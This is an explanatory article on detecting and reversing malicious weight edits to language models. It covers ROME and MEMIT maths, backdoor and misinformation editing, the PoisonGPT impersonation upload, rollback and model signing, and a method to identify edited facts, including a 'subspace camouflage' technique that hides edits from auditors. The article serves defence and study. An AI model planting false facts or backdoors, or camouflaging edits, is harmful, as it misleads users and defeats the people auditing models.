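# Reversing malicious edits to a language model and restoring what it originally knew

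## What a weight edit changes and what it means to undo it

Knowledge editing techniques change a language model's answer to a particular factual question by altering a small part of its weights, the learned numbers that determine its output. Researchers developed these techniques to keep models current without the expense of retraining. For example, if an election changes the head of government after a model is trained, an edit can update that one answer. The same operation can replace a true answer with a false one. Reversing an edit means removing the change and restoring the answers the model gave before it.

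Editing methods treat a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Eiffel Tower, located in, Paris). A knowledge edit keeps the subject and relation but changes the object, so the model gives an edited answer (such as Rome) instead of its original answer (Paris).

*Position* (Youssef, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reviews the malicious uses of model editing that researchers have demonstrated. One is the backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The paper's example is a bank's loan model that approves any application containing certain words. One editing method can plant a backdoor with as few as 15 poisoned examples and 120 seconds. Other researchers have inserted medical misinformation, or have broken a model's safety training by editing in an unethical response. Editing a single gender-biased sentence into LLaMA 3 also increased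 bias in most of the other categories tested. Sharing platforms let anyone download a model, alter it and upload it again without verification, so a doctored copy can circulate under a name close to the original's, as one did in the 2023 PoisonGPT demonstration.

### The feed-forward layer as a store of facts

A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes a vector for each token through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token's vector separately. The feed-forward part multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a non-linear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix.

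*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) proposed reading a feed-forward layer as a lookup. Each row of the layer's first matrix is a key that responds to some pattern in the text. The stronger the response, the more the corresponding row of the second matrix, the value, contributes to the output. The researchers sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer model and showed people the 25 text fragments that activated each key most strongly. These readers found at least one recurring pattern for every key, such as fragments that end in a range of times.

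The editing methods rest on a coarser version of the idea, from *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022), which treats the whole second matrix, W, as the store. The key, k, is the vector that enters W when the model reads the end of the subject's name, and the value is the output, Wk. One matrix can approximately store a great many such pairs, as long as the keys of different subjects point in different enough directions.

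Their evidence for looking there came from an experiment on GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model. For 1,000 facts the model had right, they added noise to the subject's tokens, which cut the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Then they restored the original internal states one at a time. Restoring only the state at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. At that position, the feed-forward parts contributed up to 6.6 points and attention only 1.6.

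The key depends mostly on the subject and little on the question. *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models* (Sun, Luo and colleagues, 2026) compared the vectors that a version of LLaMA 3 produces for the same subject in different sentence templates and found them highly similar. An edit is therefore tied to the subject's name, and the new value has to encode the relation and the object.

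### How ROME changes one fact

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), the method that Meng and colleagues built on this picture, changes one fact in one layer. To get the key k, the editor runs the model on the subject's name behind some 50 short random prefixes and averages the vectors that reach W at the last token of the name. To get the new value, written v∗, the editor searches numerically for a vector that makes the model produce the edited answer when it stands in for the layer's output. A penalty in the search discourages any v∗ that would also change how the model completes "[subject] is a". The editor then computes the update matrix D and adds it to W:

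D = (v∗ − Wk) kᵀC⁻¹ / (kᵀC⁻¹k), and W' = W + D

Here v∗ − Wk is the difference between the value the editor wants and the value W currently returns, and kᵀ is the key written as a row. C⁻¹ is the inverse of C = KKᵀ, where the columns of K are the keys that ordinary text produces at this layer. Meng and colleagues estimate C from a sample of Wikipedia. The denominator is a single number.

Multiplying D by k cancels the denominator and leaves exactly v∗ − Wk, so W'k = v∗. For any other key j, the edit changes the output by v∗ − Wk times (kᵀC⁻¹j)/(kᵀC⁻¹k). The side effect on j therefore depends on how much j overlaps with k, after C⁻¹ has discounted the directions that ordinary text uses most. Meng and colleagues derive the formula by minimizing the squared error on the stored pairs, subject to W'k = v∗. D is a column times a row, so it has rank one, which gives the method its name.

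The division can go badly wrong. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) reproduces a known failure with an edit that moves China to the continent of Antarctica. The denominator and the size of the update both fell three orders of magnitude outside their usual range, and perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, rose fifty-fold. An edit that placed Sri Lanka south of Australia left perplexity almost unchanged. Repairing the model after the China edit would mostly involve recovering its general ability to predict text, and restoring the fact that China is in Asia would be the smaller part.

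Three other methods recur in the literature on reversal.

*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduces MEMIT, which writes many facts at once (10,000 in one test) and spreads the change over several layers. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains that MEMIT minimizes the squared error on the new and old key-value pairs together, whereas ROME requires the edited layer to produce the new value exactly.

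*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) adds protection for other knowledge by projecting the update so that it has almost no effect on keys taken from 100,000 sampled Wikipedia facts. MEMIT balances damage to those facts against success on the new ones, whereas AlphaEdit fits the new ones using only the changes that the projection allows.

*Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021) introduces MEND, which uses small trained networks instead of such a formula. These networks take the gradient that ordinary fine-tuning on one question and answer would use and turn it into a weight update. They are trained to make the model give the new answer, with a penalty for any change in its output on unrelated inputs.

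### A worked example

A store with two rows and two columns is enough to show what an edit does. Let C be the identity matrix, so that it drops out of the formula, and write matrices row by row:

- W = [[2, 0], [0, 3]] and k = (1, 0), so the original value is Wk = (2, 0).
- The editor wants v∗ = (0, 4), so the gap v∗ − Wk is (−2, 4).
- The denominator kᵀk is 1, so D = [[−2, 0], [4, 0]].
- The edited matrix is W' = W + D = [[0, 0], [4, 3]].

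The edited matrix returns (0, 4) for k, as intended. A key that doesn't overlap with k, such as (0, 1), still returns (0, 3). The key (1, 1) overlaps with k, so its value changes from (2, 3) to (0, 7).

Subtracting the update gives W' − D = [[0 + 2, 0], [4 − 4, 3]] = [[2, 0], [0, 3]], which is exactly W. In a rollback, the defender either subtracts a known update matrix, as here, or restores a saved copy of the weights. On a real model, restoring the saved copy is safer because computers store weights at limited precision, so adding and then subtracting D can leave small rounding errors.

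Without D or a saved copy, a defender cannot calculate the original matrix from W'. Suppose the original had been [[5, 0], [1, 3]]. The same edit, with the same key and new value, would then have used D = [[−5, 0], [3, 0]] and produced the same W'. Many different originals lead to the same edited matrix, so the defender needs more information to choose between them.

### Three standards of restoration

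"Undoing" an edit can mean three different things, and published results are hard to compare without knowing which one the experimenters meant.

The strictest standard for undoing an edit is that every weight returns to its earlier value. This restores all of the model's behaviour, including behaviour that nobody has thought to test. A rollback meets this standard.

A weaker standard requires the repaired model to assign the same next-token probabilities as the original for every input. The weights may still differ. For example, reordering the hidden units of a feed-forward layer and reordering its two matrices to match leaves every output unchanged. No one can check every possible input, so experimenters test a sample, and their results may not hold for other kinds of input.

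The weakest standard requires only that the repaired model give the original answer to the edited question. In the small example, the matrix [[2, 0], [0, 0]] meets this standard because it returns (2, 0) for k, just as W did. But it returns (0, 0) for the key (0, 1), where W returned (0, 3), so the repair has destroyed the only other fact in the store.

Even the weakest standard for reversing an edit requires more than deleting it. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, use this requirement to distinguish reversal from machine unlearning. Both remove something unwanted with as little side damage as possible, but reversal must also restore the behaviour that the edit replaced. If a model answered Paris before an edit, Rome after it, and Madrid after an attempted reversal, the edit is gone but the original answer has not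 been restored.

All three standards refer to the model's original answers, which may have been false. Before any edit, GPT-2 XL described the physicist Robert Millikan as an astronomer. When Meng and colleagues used MEND to insert the claim that Pierre Curie worked in medicine, the model also began to describe Millikan as a medical scientist. A perfect reversal of that edit would restore the description of Millikan as an astronomer. Correcting that original error is a separate step, and the defender would need a source other than the original weights to know that Millikan was a physicist.

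Millikan is one of many such cases. Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements for testing edits, each paired with its true counterpart. On their test portion, the unedited GPT-2 XL gave the false answer more probability than the true one in 22.2% of cases. In those cases, restoring the original model also restores its preference for the false answer.

### How researchers measure a repair

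Most of the experiments on reversal report some of the following measures.

| Measure | What it records | What a good repair shows |
|---|---|---|
| Reversal accuracy | Share of edited prompts that give the original model's output again | High |
| Editing accuracy | Share of edited prompts that still give the edited answer | Low |
| KL divergence | How far the repaired model's output probabilities lie from the original model's | Near zero; zero means identical |
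| Efficacy | Share of edited prompts on which the model prefers the intended answer | High, when the intended answer is the original one |
| Paraphrase success | The same preference on rewordings of the prompt | High |
| Neighbourhood success | Share of prompts about related subjects on which the model still prefers the right answer | As high as before the edit |

Efficacy, paraphrase success and neighbourhood success come from research on making edits, and *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) still defines them by the same comparisons of probability. "Prefers" means only that one of two named answers has the higher probability; a third answer may beat both. For an attacker, the intended answer is the false one. On GPT-2 XL, ROME scored 100% on efficacy, 96.4% on paraphrases and 75.4% on neighbouring subjects, where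 the unedited model scored 78.1%, so an attack of this sort disturbs neighbouring subjects little. The same measures apply when a defender makes a second edit to restore the fact, with the original answer as the intended one.

Reversal accuracy and editing accuracy come from *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (Youssef, Zhao and colleagues, 2025). The two need not add up to 100%, because a repaired model can give an answer that is neither the original nor the edited one. The paper measures reversal accuracy by comparing only the next token, which can overstate how often the repair restores the original answer. In one of its examples, the original LLaMA 3 continued "Tim Tebow plays" with "for the New York Mets", and the repaired model continued it with "for the New York Jets". This counts as a successful reversal because both continuations start with "for".

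A test of preference is even easier to pass. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (Holmov, Youssef and colleagues, 2026) reports how often a repaired model prefers the original answer to the edited one and how often its top prediction matches the original model's. In one experiment on LLaMA-3.2, the figures were 90% and 75%, so the success rate for the same edits differed by 15 points depending on the measure.

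KL divergence compares the probabilities that the original and repaired models give to every token, including those below the top answer. If p(t) is the probability the original model gives to token t and q(t) the probability the repaired model gives it, the divergence is the sum over all tokens of p(t) log(p(t)/q(t)). Suppose the original model put 60% on Paris and 40% on Rome, and the repaired one puts 90% on Paris and 10% on Rome. Reversal accuracy counts this as a full success because Paris comes first both times, but the KL divergence is 0.31 (with natural logarithms). KL divergence is the natural measure if the standard is equal probabilities everywhere, but a result covers only the prompts it was computed on. Youssef and colleagues averaged it over the edited prompts, so their figures show how well the model's answers to those prompts recovered. They used six standard language tasks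 to check for damage elsewhere.

### What a defender may have

How much a defender can repair depends most on what they have besides the suspect model. The best case is having reference weights, a copy of the model from before the edit. The defender can restore that copy, or subtract one set of weights from the other to get the difference, D. D also reveals much about what the editor changed. Sun and colleagues treat this as a privacy leak, because people also use edits to remove personal data from models.

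Failing that, there may be sibling models, which people have fine-tuned from the same original. *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models* (2024) estimates the original weights from several models fine-tuned with LoRA, a method that adds a low-rank matrix to existing weights. This helps only if the edit came after the siblings branched off, because an edit already in the original would be in every sibling and therefore in the estimate.

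A defender who has neither the original weights nor a record of the editing may still know which fact was edited. Jiang and colleagues work in this setting, with only the edited model and a list of subject-relation pairs identified as edited. In the small example, such a defender can compute k = (1, 0) and conclude that the edit changed only the first column of W', so the second column, (0, 3), must be original. The first column originally held 2 and 0, but the defender can't recover those values from W'. If the defender also knows the original answer, they can make a counter-edit, which is a second edit that computes a suitable value for that answer and writes it in.

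In the hardest case, called blind repair, the defender has only the edited weights, does not know which fact or behaviour the editor changed, and may not be sure that anyone changed anything. Youssef and colleagues approach this case with singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces, each a column times a row, ordered by size. If an edit adds one unusually strong rank-one matrix, it may account for most of the largest pieces of W'. The defender can then drop the k largest pieces (k here is a count, not the key) and keep the rest. Youssef and colleagues call the result a bottom-rank approximation.

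Dropping the largest piece fails completely in the small example. W has two pieces, of sizes 3 and 2. W' has only one, of size 5, which combines the 4 from the edit with the 3 from the original, so dropping it leaves a matrix of zeros. The matrices in real models have thousands of pieces, so dropping a few of the largest removes a much smaller proportion of the matrix. Whether those few contain the edit and little else varies between models and has to be tested by experiment.

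## PoisonGPT: replacing a tampered model with a trusted copy

*PoisonGPT*, by Huynh and Hardouin, describes a demonstration that their company, Mithril Security, staged in July 2023. They altered GPT-J-6B, an open six-billion-parameter model from the research group EleutherAI, and uploaded the altered version to the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. An untouched copy of the model was still available at the time.

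They downloaded the genuine model and used ROME to insert one false fact. The subject was "first man who landed on the moon" and the new object was "Yuri Gagarin", the Soviet cosmonaut who was the first human in space. When they asked the edited model who first set foot on the moon, it named Gagarin, but it answered another question correctly.

Huynh and Hardouin also ran both models on ToxiGen, a benchmark about toxic language, and the accuracies differed by only 0.1%. They concluded that evaluations can hardly detect such an edit. One toxicity benchmark is weak evidence for that, since it does not test knowledge of the moon landing, but the result is consistent with the small side effects that Meng and colleagues measured for ROME.

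Mithril uploaded the model from an account called EleuterAI, without the "h". Only EleutherAI's administrators can upload under the real name, so the attack relied on users mistyping or misreading it. According to Vice's *Researchers Demonstrate AI ‘Supply Chain’ Disinfo Attack With 'PoisonGPT'* (2023), the page warned that this was not the real EleutherAI and that the model was for research only, but it did not mention the false fact. Users downloaded the model more than 40 times before Hugging Face disabled the repository. Huynh told Vice that most of them probably knew what they were getting. By Mithril's account, Hugging Face acted because Mithril had publicly admitted that the model was malicious, so the case doesn't show that the platform could have found the edit by itself. Mithril was promoting a product for proving where models come from, so it had a commercial reason to stress the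 danger.

Disabling the repository stopped new downloads but left the existing copies as they were. Anyone who was running one needed a rollback.

### The rollback procedure

The user first needs reference weights that predate the edit. Mithril Security uploaded *gpt-j-6B* (2023), a copy of the edited model under the company's name, on 2 July 2023, according to its commit history. EleutherAI had published the original well before then. The user should also note which revision they download, because publishers sometimes replace files. EleutherAI uploaded its weights with the message "correct checkpoint", which suggests that an earlier file was wrong.

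The next step is to compare file hashes. A hash is a short string computed from all the bytes in a file, and changing any byte changes it. If the hashes match, the files are identical for all practical purposes. If they differ, the cause may be harmless. For example, EleutherAI's *gpt-j-6b* repository stores the PyTorch weights in one 24.2 GB file, while Mithril Security's repository of the same name stores them in three files with the same total size, so the hashes would differ even if every weight were equal. A file hash also doesn't show how much has changed. *TensorDex* (2026) explains that a hash treats the file as a single unit, so one altered byte hides everything the two versions still share.

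The user therefore has to look inside the files and compare tensors, the named arrays of numbers that hold each layer's weights. *ZipLLM* (2025) describes a storage system that hashes each tensor in a model file separately to avoid storing duplicates. Comparing these hashes also shows a defender which tensors differ. Both copies of GPT-J take up about four bytes per parameter, so the user can compare the values directly. If one copy had lower precision, rounding would make almost every tensor look altered, and the user would first have to round the reference weights in the same way.

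After a single ROME edit, the tampered and trusted copies should differ in only one weight matrix. According to Youssef and colleagues, ROME modifies 1% or less of a model's parameters. If several layers differ, someone has done more than insert one fact with ROME. The difference between the two copies, D, is worth saving as evidence of what the edit was about.

The user then copies the reference tensors over the altered ones or discards the whole download. Discarding it is simpler for PoisonGPT, which contains nothing worth keeping. Copying individual tensors makes sense if other layers hold changes the user wants to keep. Even with restored weights, the model could still give different answers if its tokenizer or configuration file was altered. The tokenizer converts text into the numbers the model reads, and the configuration file can change how the model picks its words.

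Finally, the user hashes the restored tensors again and asks both the restored model and the reference model the moon question, along with some rewordings of it. If the hashes match, the answers add little evidence about the weights, but they can show that a server is still loading the old files.

Only rollback meets the strictest standard of restoration, because counter-edits, filters and further training all calculate new weights, which would match the originals only by coincidence. With rollback, the defender also doesn't need to know which fact changed or how many edits there were. If Mithril had secretly inserted a second falsehood, a rollback would have removed it, whereas a counter-edit on the moon landing would have left it in place.

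Restoring a model does not always require a complete second copy. Meng and colleagues' code for *Rank-One Model Editing (ROME)* returns the edited model together with the original values of the weights it changed. Mithril's script stored these values in a variable, so the company could have reversed its edit by restoring one matrix. Attackers have no reason to share the original values, but an organisation that edits its own models can keep them.

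### When honest training came after the edit

Suppose a school had downloaded PoisonGPT and spent a month training it on history lessons. Its weights are now

W_now = W + D + F

where W is the original, D the malicious edit and F the total change from the honest training. Restoring W removes the edit and the month's work. Subtracting D leaves W + F, which keeps the work, but the school can only do this if it knows D. Comparing its current model with EleutherAI's original gives D + F, and the sum alone does not show where one ends and the other begins.

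In this example the school could recover the edit, D, by subtracting EleutherAI's weights, W, from the PoisonGPT download, which is W + D. A defender should therefore keep the tampered file, stored offline, until the repair is finished. Knowing F works equally well. If the school had trained F as a separate add-on file and left the downloaded weights alone, it could attach that file to the clean original.

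Even then, W + F is generally not the model that honest training alone would have produced. Training calculates each change from the current weights, so F depends on D. Take a model with a single weight, W = 2, and honest training that moves the weight halfway towards 10:

- The edit adds D = 4, which makes the weight 6.
- Training moves it halfway from 6 to 10, so F = 2 and the weight is 8.
- Subtracting D leaves 4.
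- Without the edit, training would have moved the weight from 2 to 6.

The training had already undone half of the edit, and subtracting all of D removed that half a second time. In general, if training closes a fraction a of the gap to its target, subtraction misses the right weight by −aD, so it is exact only when a = 0. When a = 1, the training has erased the edit completely, and subtracting D adds a new error of the same size.

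In a real model this fraction varies with the direction in weight space. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) proves a related result for linear models. If two models with different weights take the same number of gradient steps on the same data, the part of their difference perpendicular to the data's inputs stays unchanged, and only the rest changes. The proof uses gradient ascent, which some unlearning methods use to remove data and which enlarges the rest of the difference. Ordinary training with small enough steps would shrink it. By this reasoning, lessons on medieval trade should leave D largely intact, so the school could subtract it with little error, while lessons on the space race are more likely to have partly overwritten D.

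*Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025) calls the favourable condition weight disentanglement, meaning that each change to the weights affects the output only on its own kind of input. Subtraction becomes less reliable the further D and F are from meeting that condition.

The same problem arises when a model's owner has logged every training update. In *Amnesiac Machine Learning*, Graves, Nagisetty and Ganesh (2020) proposed removing a batch of data by subtracting the updates logged for it. They note that a network trained on batches 0, 1 and 2, with batch 1's update then subtracted, differs from one trained only on 0 and 2, because batch 2 would have produced a different update. The difference is small when few batches are removed, but after larger removals the network needs some fine-tuning to recover. Their experiments used image classifiers. *Unrolling SGD* (2021) splits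 the effect of training algebraically into a sum of gradients at the starting weights, which an owner can add back, and a sum of terms that tie each step to the steps before it, which are hard to remove.

Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, provide indirect evidence of how much the mismatch matters in a language model. They took the weight change from fine-tuning one version of a model and added it to another version, much as a defender would add F to a clean W. In their most controlled test, they fine-tuned five checkpoints from the training of OLMo 2 7B, an open model, on the same mathematics data. The last checkpoint scored 65.5% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, before fine-tuning and 75.5% after it. Adding the change learned on the previous checkpoint instead raised the score to 77.1%, but adding the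 change learned on the earliest one lowered it to 19.6%. So F can work well on weights similar to those it was learned on, but it can do serious damage if the weights are too different. One ROME edit changes a single matrix, so the models before and after it are probably similar in this sense, though they might not be if the update is unusually large, of the kind that breaks a model.

The defender can get exactly the model that honest training would have produced only by going back to W and repeating the training. *Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) describes a system that records the order of the examples, the random seeds and the learning rates, and can then repeat a training run from an earlier checkpoint with selected examples left out. On a model with 2.8 billion parameters, the replay matched a separately executed run in every stored value. The same approach would let a defender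 repeat the honest training from W without the edit. But someone must have set up the recording before training began, and the defender would have to repeat all the training since the edit. The experiments also ran on single GPUs with fixed software. A defender with the honest data but no such record can still retrain from W and get a model free of the edit, although it won't match any particular earlier model.

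Saving every update would take far more storage than saving occasional checkpoints. For a model of GPT-J's size, 10,000 full updates at 24.2 GB each would take about 242 terabytes. *Revisiting the Past* (2025) calls such logs prohibitive for large language models and relies on the few checkpoints that developers usually keep. Those checkpoints and a record of each deliberate edit would be enough for most rollbacks.

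### Choosing a copy to trust

With PoisonGPT, choosing a trusted copy was easy because the tampering happened outside EleutherAI, the original model's publisher. But an employee or intruder at a publisher could alter a model between training and release. The official download would then contain the edit, and rolling back to it would not remove the falsehood. Matching hashes across many mirrors would not rule this out, since all of them could have copied the same upload.

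The defender then needs a copy from further back, ideally a training checkpoint that other people stored. If there are several and the false answer is known, the defender can ask each one the question and start from the newest that still gives the original answer. This test can mislead, because an early checkpoint may not have learned the fact yet, and a backdoor will not show unless the tester happens to use its trigger. Ordinary full training changes weights throughout the model, so if two neighbouring checkpoints differ in only one matrix, that suggests an edit. If normal training also took place between the two, its changes will hide the edit. Going further back lowers the risk of including the edit but loses more legitimate training.

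Rollback is impossible if the edit predates the oldest surviving copy. Outsiders also can't easily check a publisher's model by repeating its training. Huynh and Hardouin considered it practically impossible to reproduce a model's exact weights, even from a fully open recipe, because of randomness in hardware and software. The replay experiments show that exact reproduction is possible when someone prepares the run in advance, but they were smaller than the runs companies use to train their largest models.

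### What signed model files prove

A digital signature can show that a stored copy is the one its publisher released. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the Open Source Security Foundation's standard format for signing models. The publisher lists every file in the model with its hash and signs the list with a private key. Anyone can recompute the hashes and check the signature with the matching public key. Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its own catalogue.

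The defender can therefore roll back to reference weights from any mirror or old disk, however untrustworthy, as long as they match the signed list. The signature does not contain the weights, so if nobody kept a copy, the defender can prove that the model has changed but has nothing to restore it from.

The defender must also check who signed the model. Mithril could have validly signed its tampered model as EleuterAI, and only a defender who required the signer to be EleutherAI would have rejected it. Signing keys can also be stolen, a risk that some signing systems reduce by issuing certificates that expire quickly.

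A signature does not prove that a model was sound when the publisher signed it. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), warns that an insider could tamper with a model between the end of training and publication. It recommends signing as early as possible and again on release. If the two signed lists have different entries for the weights, the defender knows that the change happened between the two signings and can go back to the earlier version. An edit made before the first signature would pass both checks.

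To fit a model on an ordinary computer, many people download a quantized version, in which someone has rounded the weights to about four bits each. The original signature does not cover this file. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the most-downloaded repositories of such files on Hugging Face. None recorded enough about how its file was made for an outsider to rebuild it bit for bit under their protocol. In a trial on four repositories that disclosed more, they could not reproduce any of the four-bit files they tested from the published information. Once they had worked out the missing settings, they could rebuild seven of eight target files exactly. A user with a suspect quantized model can avoid this problem by quantizing the signed full-precision weights again. But if those weights already contain the edit, the new file may well contain it too,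 and an exact rebuild would not reveal it.

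## Comparing copies to identify an edit or rebuild the original

A rollback removes a malicious edit, but it also removes every other change made since the reference copy was saved. Suppose a hospital makes 99 useful corrections to its model's knowledge of drugs, and an intruder adds a false dosage to the same batch. Restoring the reference copy removes all 100 edits. To keep the 99, the hospital has to find the false one, and it can start by subtracting the reference copy's weights from the edited model's.

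Sun and colleagues showed how much that difference reveals. They designed their method as a privacy attack, but a defender can run the same calculation on a suspect model. The researchers suggest auditors could use it to check what an update was for.

### From the difference to the subject

The analyst uses the update matrix D from the shallowest layer that the editor changed. All the layers below that layer are identical in the two models, so the same keys reach it in both.

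The rank of D gives the number of edited facts. ROME's update has rank one, and MEMIT's update for N facts is a sum of N rank-one pieces, one per fact. The rank is exactly N if the facts' keys are linearly independent and so are their value changes. The count may be too low if the editor changed two facts about one subject, because their keys would be nearly the same. Rounding in the saved weights also adds many tiny pieces to D, which the analyst has to ignore.

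To find the subjects, the analyst has to recover their keys. Sun and colleagues rearrange MEMIT's formula into

D = A EᵀC⁻¹

where the columns of E are the keys of the edited subjects, A depends on the new values, and C is the matrix of ordinary keys that also appears in ROME's formula. Multiplying by C cancels C⁻¹ and leaves DC = A Eᵀ. Every row of DC is then a mixture of the edited subjects' keys and nothing else.

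A small example shows why this step matters. Let C = [[4, 0], [0, 1]], and let a ROME edit change the value for the key (1, 1) by (5, −5). The formula gives D = [[1, 4], [−1, −4]], whose rows are multiples of (1, 4) rather than of the key. Multiplying by C gives DC = [[4, 4], [−4, −4]], whose rows are multiples of the key.

The analyst cannot read a name directly from a vector, so they also need a list of candidate subjects. They put each name into the same stock sentence, such as "The mother tongue of … is", run it through the reference model and record the key at the end of the name. A singular value decomposition of DC gives the space that the edited keys span. Each candidate's score is the share of its key's length that lies in that space, and the N highest scores identify the edited subjects. For a single edit, the score is the absolute cosine of the angle between the candidate's key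 and the edited key.

In the small case, suppose the edited subject is the Eiffel Tower. The stock sentence differs from the one the editor used, so it gives a slightly different key, (2, 3). Big Ben's key is (1, 4). The Eiffel Tower scores 0.98 and Big Ben 0.86, so the analyst correctly picks the Eiffel Tower. Without the multiplication by C, the Eiffel Tower would have scored 0.94 and Big Ben 1.00, and the analyst would have picked Big Ben.

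AlphaEdit uses a projection in place of MEMIT's C⁻¹, so the analyst skips the multiplication and applies the same projection to the candidates' keys. D doesn't contain the part of a key that the projection removes, but the remaining part is enough to tell subjects apart.

### From the subject to the question

The key depends little on the question, so the analyst has to find the relation by running both models and comparing their entropy, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token. An editing method makes the model nearly certain of the new answer, so entropy usually falls sharply on the edited question and much less on other questions about the same subject.

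For each question on a second list of candidates, Sun and colleagues compute

score = (entropy before − entropy after) / entropy after

with a tiny constant added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. A question whose entropy falls from 1.2 to 0.1 scores 11, while one whose entropy falls from 2.0 to 1.6 scores only 0.25. The reference model matters here too. When the researchers looked only at the edited Llama 3 and chose the question with the lowest entropy, they were right for 35% of edits. The score that uses both models was right for 51%.

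With the subject and the question in hand, the analyst asks the reference model and reads off the original answer.

The entropy test fails in two ways. First, other questions about the same subject can score higher than the true one. After an edit to where the band Anaal Nathrakh was created, the model seems to have treated the name as something with a location, such as a company. Several questions about headquarters and development sites outscored the true question, which came 17th. Second, some edits conflict with the statistics in C. The new answer becomes more probable without the model becoming confident in it, so entropy rises and the true question drops to near the bottom of the list.

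### How well the method works

Sun and colleagues edited three models, using facts from CounterFact and from zsRE, a set of questions and answers. Their lists held about 2,000 subjects and 1,000 questions. These are the results for batches of 100 edits, averaged over five runs:

| Model and editing method | Subjects found, CounterFact | Right question first, CounterFact | Right question in top 20, CounterFact | Subjects found, zsRE | Right question in top 20, zsRE |
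|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 95% | 50% | 99% | 99% | 83% |
| GPT-J, AlphaEdit | 96% | 52% | 100% | 99% | 87% |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct, MEMIT | 99% | 51% | 94% | 99% | 76% |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct, AlphaEdit | 99% | 45% | 87% | 99% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, MEMIT | 94% | 47% | 97% | 98% | 55% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, AlphaEdit | 95% | 43% | 96% | 99% | 42% |

In their main result, for Llama3-8B-Instruct on CounterFact, the researchers report a subject recall above 99% and a semantic similarity of 88%. The second figure is the average similarity in meaning between the true question and the five best guesses, as scored by a separate language model, not the share of guesses that were right.

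For single edits with ROME, the method found the subject every time on all three models, but each figure comes from only five runs with one edit each. The evidence for batches is much stronger, and the method still found at least 94% of the subjects when the researchers applied as many as ten batches of 100 edits in a row.

Having the weights makes it much easier to find the edited subjects. Sun and colleagues also tried comparing only the two models' outputs. With 100 edits to Llama 3 on CounterFact, this method found 68% of the subjects after MEMIT and 45% after AlphaEdit.

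Errors add up over the procedure. The procedure recovered the original answer for 32% of MEMIT edits on the same model and dataset when it used only the best-ranked question, and for 74% when it tried the top 20. On zsRE, the figures were 7% and 42%.

### Using the result to decide what to undo

A defender can manage with a less accurate ranking of questions than these figures suggest. For 100 edits, the top 20 questions on each subject add up to 2,000, which a computer can quickly put to both models. The defender then looks for answers that changed. If the hospital kept a record of its own 99 corrections, it can set those aside and examine the rest.

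The method needs lists that contain the right subject and the right question. Long lists of subjects lower performance only slightly. When Sun and colleagues enlarged theirs to ten million with names from the film database IMDb, recall for Llama 3 on CounterFact fell from 99% to 96%. Longer lists of questions sometimes lowered performance more. When the list grew from 1,000 to 10,000 questions, Llama 3 lost two points on CounterFact, but on zsRE the share of Qwen's edits with the right question in the top 20 fell from 63% to 52%.

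No list of names will include a nonsense word that an attacker invented as a trigger, but that edit would still add to the rank of D. A defender who can explain only 99 of 100 edits therefore knows that one is missing. Rolling back the whole batch and redoing the wanted edits is then safer than guessing.

The defender also needs C and must know which editing method the attacker used. C can be estimated from little text. Against MEMIT, an estimate from 100 samples of ordinary text worked about as well as the usual one from 100,000. Guessing the method may be harder if the attacker wrote their own variant.

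### Camouflage

Sun and colleagues also propose a way for honest editors to hide what they changed. Their *subspace camouflage* mixes the keys of unrelated, real subjects into the update without changing its effect on the intended subjects. An analyst who runs the procedure then tends to find these decoys instead of the edited subjects.

The camouflage hides batches of edits fairly well. On Llama 3, the edited subjects fell from the top of the candidate list to an average position of nearly 400 out of about 2,000, and the edits remained about as effective as before. Stronger camouflage damaged the edits and made the model get more facts about the decoy subjects wrong. Single ROME edits were harder to hide. Even at the strongest setting, the true subject ranked about 17th on average on CounterFact and 30th on zsRE, so a defender who checked the first hundred names would probably still find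 it.

Sun and colleagues prove that D alone does not show whether an editor used camouflage. A malicious editor could therefore use camouflage to steer the hospital towards the wrong subjects. But camouflage does not stop a defender from replacing the altered matrices with reference weights. The camouflaged update also has the same rank as the plain one, so the defender can still count the edits, and the two models still give different answers if someone happens to ask the edited question.

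### When training is part of the difference

The count relies on D having low rank, as it does after these edits but not after ordinary training. *Sparsity May Be All You Need* (2025) compared two open models, Gemma 2B and Mistral 7B, with their instruction-tuned versions. The differences had full or nearly full rank in every weight matrix except Gemma's token embeddings. If a suspect model has had that kind of training as well as an edit, the rank of the difference can't be used to count the facts an editor changed.

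A low rank can also be misleading. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026), an attacker damages a model's safety training by fine-tuning it on 5 to 100 harmful examples. The defender has both versions of the model but not the examples. The attacker uses rank-16 LoRA, so the difference between the two versions of each matrix has a rank of at most 16, however many examples the attacker used.

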